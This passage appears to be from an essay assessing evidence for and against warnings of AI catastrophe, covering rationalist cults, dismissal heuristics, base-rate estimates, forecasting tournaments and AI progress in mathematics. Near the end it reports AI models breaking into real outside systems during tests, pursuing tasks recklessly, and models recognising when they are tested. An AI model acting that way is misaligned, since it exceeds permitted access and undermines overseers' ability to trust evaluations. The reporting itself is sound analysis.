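The best-documented abuses happened in small splinter groups. Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups for the 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* and counted perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs. The worst are the Zizians, whom investigators and journalists have linked to six violent deaths. The journalist Max Read, who writes from outside the rationalist community, also calls them a cult. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, faces allegations of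 rape. At Leverage Research, a research organization, some teams spent hours analyzing one another's minds and came to believe in demons.

Brennan blames several features of the wider community. Yudkowsky's essays implied that readers could join a small elite that would shape humanity's future, which attracted lonely and desperate people. Members also admired acting on unusual beliefs. Fear of AI made things worse, because someone who thinks human survival is at stake can justify almost any sacrifice. Groups with a goal outside themselves did better. For example, the Leverage team that worked on a cryptocurrency stayed more normal than the teams that held ten-hour psychological sessions.

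Brennan defends the community as "remarkably functional" as a whole and says that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running a cult. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Nobody has counted cases to test this. Brennan belongs to the community, and some of the interviewees were former partners. These ties gave Brennan unusual access but also reasons to be lenient.

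Inferring from this history that AI is safe would be the genetic fallacy. Josh Marshall makes this point in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, although he finds the community's ideas absurd and its prominence in AI troubling.

The community's influence does affect how much evidence its members' agreement provides. Marshall notes that Coxon spent formative years among London rationalists, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people in the industry interested in the subject. People who took the idea from one man add little evidence beyond his word, like the followers of Goldman's guru. Most people who found the first arguments weak will also have left, which is the selection effect Philip Trammell described. Hinton's view is stronger evidence because he had worked on the technology for decades and had to change his mind about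 how soon it would arrive.

Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many friends in these circles, says in *EA Safety* (2026) that people in them are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. CERN's critics made a similar complaint about the confident claims that the Large Hadron Collider was safe.

### Eight reasons not to listen

In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger listed eight rules of thumb that a busy colleague might use to dismiss the warning about AI risk without studying it. He thought several of the rules rested on misunderstandings. A senior safety researcher objected that the list mocked reasonable doubts. Another commenter separated two claims within one of the rules, that research is hard when nobody can test the result and that people should believe only what somebody has tested. The second claim would rule out acting on almost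 any warning about the future.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, wrote that even after learning the arguments he found six of the eight compelling, and that all six made him distinctly more skeptical. Several have weakened since then:

| Reason to dismiss the warning | Shah's view | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only non-experts worry | Not on his list | False |
| Alarms about technology have usually been wrong | Compelling | Depends on which alarms count |
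| Nobody can explain how it would happen | Compelling | Detailed scenarios exist, but critics call them speculation |
| It comes from science fiction | Not on his list | Still weak |
| Nobody can test it | Compelling | True of extinction, not of smaller failures |
| It is too extreme | Compelling | Unchanged |
| The AI systems I work with are stupid | Compelling | Much weaker |
| It is too far off to work on | Compelling | Much weaker, since some insiders expect superintelligence within a few years |

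The results of applying these rules changed between 2019 and 2026. A researcher who had used them for screening in 2019 would have had good reason to look again, but one who had used them to reach a verdict would have had no reason to notice the change.

### Which past cases count?

In late 2024 the investor Sarah Guo told a conference panel that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world. The moderator, Kevin Roose, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending.

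Defenders of the warning replied in 2025 that the comparison was wrong. Victorians feared that trains would drive passengers mad and that electric wires would kill people, but there was no sign that experts had expected either invention to wipe out humanity. Physicists had reassured the public about the Large Hadron Collider, whereas many leading AI researchers were alarmed. The defenders also asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody supplied one, although the question reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic. The defenders conceded that some groups had proposed strict rules for AI systems that turned out to be harmless, and that the charge would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years.

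The reply works against Guo's examples but doesn't address a stronger one, Edward Teller's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Experts raised that false alarm about their own technology, and everyone's survival was at stake. However, they could settle the question with a calculation, and nobody has found a comparable calculation for AI.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to estimate a base rate for AI causing human extinction by 2070, using counts from several reference classes. His estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. One class, the arrival of a much more intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and many large animals died out, gives an average of about 7 percent. Another, known threats to humanity such as asteroids and engineered diseases, gives about 0.005 percent.

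A third class is earlier inventions that seemed threatening. None has caused extinction, so he used a standard correction that avoids an estimate of zero. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance for the next one is

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

If 7 past inventions count as threatening, the estimated risk of extinction is about 6 percent, and if 80 do, it is about 0.6 percent. The estimate therefore depends on a judgment about which inventions were threatening. It also relies on a record with no human extinction, though no one could be alive to observe any other record.

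Freitas-Groff acknowledges that opponents can trade reference classes forever, which he calls "reference-class tennis". He still finds it useful to see which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate of the risk. He thinks the warning about AI is not a Pascal's mugging, but that most reference classes don't imply that extinction is more likely than not.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that animal extinctions and industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Without a reference class or a tested theory, they say, estimates of existential risk from AI are guesses. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median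 superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38 percent. Few participants changed their minds after months of paid attempts at persuasion.

Track records can't settle this disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. Showing reliably that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published risk estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

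Their argument is strong against any government that treats 3 percent as a measurement, but it is equally strong against anyone who treats 0.38 percent as one, and it does not support a figure of zero. The disagreement also matters more for some decisions than others. Even at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is about 800,000 lives, which would justify a great deal of research if research could help. Halting an entire industry would cost far more, so for that decision it matters a great deal whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 6.

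### What has come true so far

The warning combines a forecast about technology with a forecast about harm:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes powerful enough) × P(catastrophe if it does)

Part of the first forecast can already be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a chance of about 2 percent that by 2025 AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The experts gave it about 9 percent. It happened in July 2025.

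AI then succeeded at research mathematics, so people who had called such abilities absurd were wrong. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of exactly how fast computers can multiply very large matrices. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by a writer on the LessWrong forum, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

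Suppose a skeptic in 2019 saw a 1 percent chance that powerful AI would arrive and a 10 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did, for an overall estimate of 0.1 percent. If the results of 2026 persuade him to raise the first estimate to 50 percent, his overall estimate becomes 5 percent, though he has learned nothing new about the harm. The 10 percent estimate may deserve more doubt, since George Wise found that forecasters judge a technology's effects less well than the technology itself.

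Some smaller failures of the predicted kind have also occurred. Besides the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, Claude models broke into real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins.

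These incidents are better evidence for the warning than essays are, but they are not strong evidence that AI will cause extinction. People who expect a catastrophe predicted that AI systems would ignore limits while pursuing a goal, and these systems did. But the classic prediction was that they would seek power and resist being shut down, and Anthropic's models were carrying out a task people had given them. People who expect AI to remain a useful but sometimes dangerous tool would also have expected accidents like these. Many skeptics accept dangers on that scale. Marcus says AI has many real risks, and the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

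Good behavior in tests is also becoming weaker evidence of safety. Coxon told Axios that models now recognize when people are testing them. A dangerous model that recognizes a test can behave well to pass it, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is closer to 1 than before.

Barnett and his colleagues object that the case for doom is unfalsifiable, and for the next few years that is nearly true. Suppose a critic puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 0.1 percent, against Hubinger's 10 percent. Survival through the decade would have a probability of 99.9 percent on the critic's view and 90 percent on Hubinger's, a likelihood ratio of 0.9. It would therefore barely count against Hubinger's estimate, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

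Other forecasts have dates that people can check. The AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI progress, expects that during 2027 an AI will be able to match a human researcher at a leading company. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that AI would make normal life impossible within a year, through war, disease or worse. If this has not happened by November 2027, that will be mild evidence against his view, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.8.
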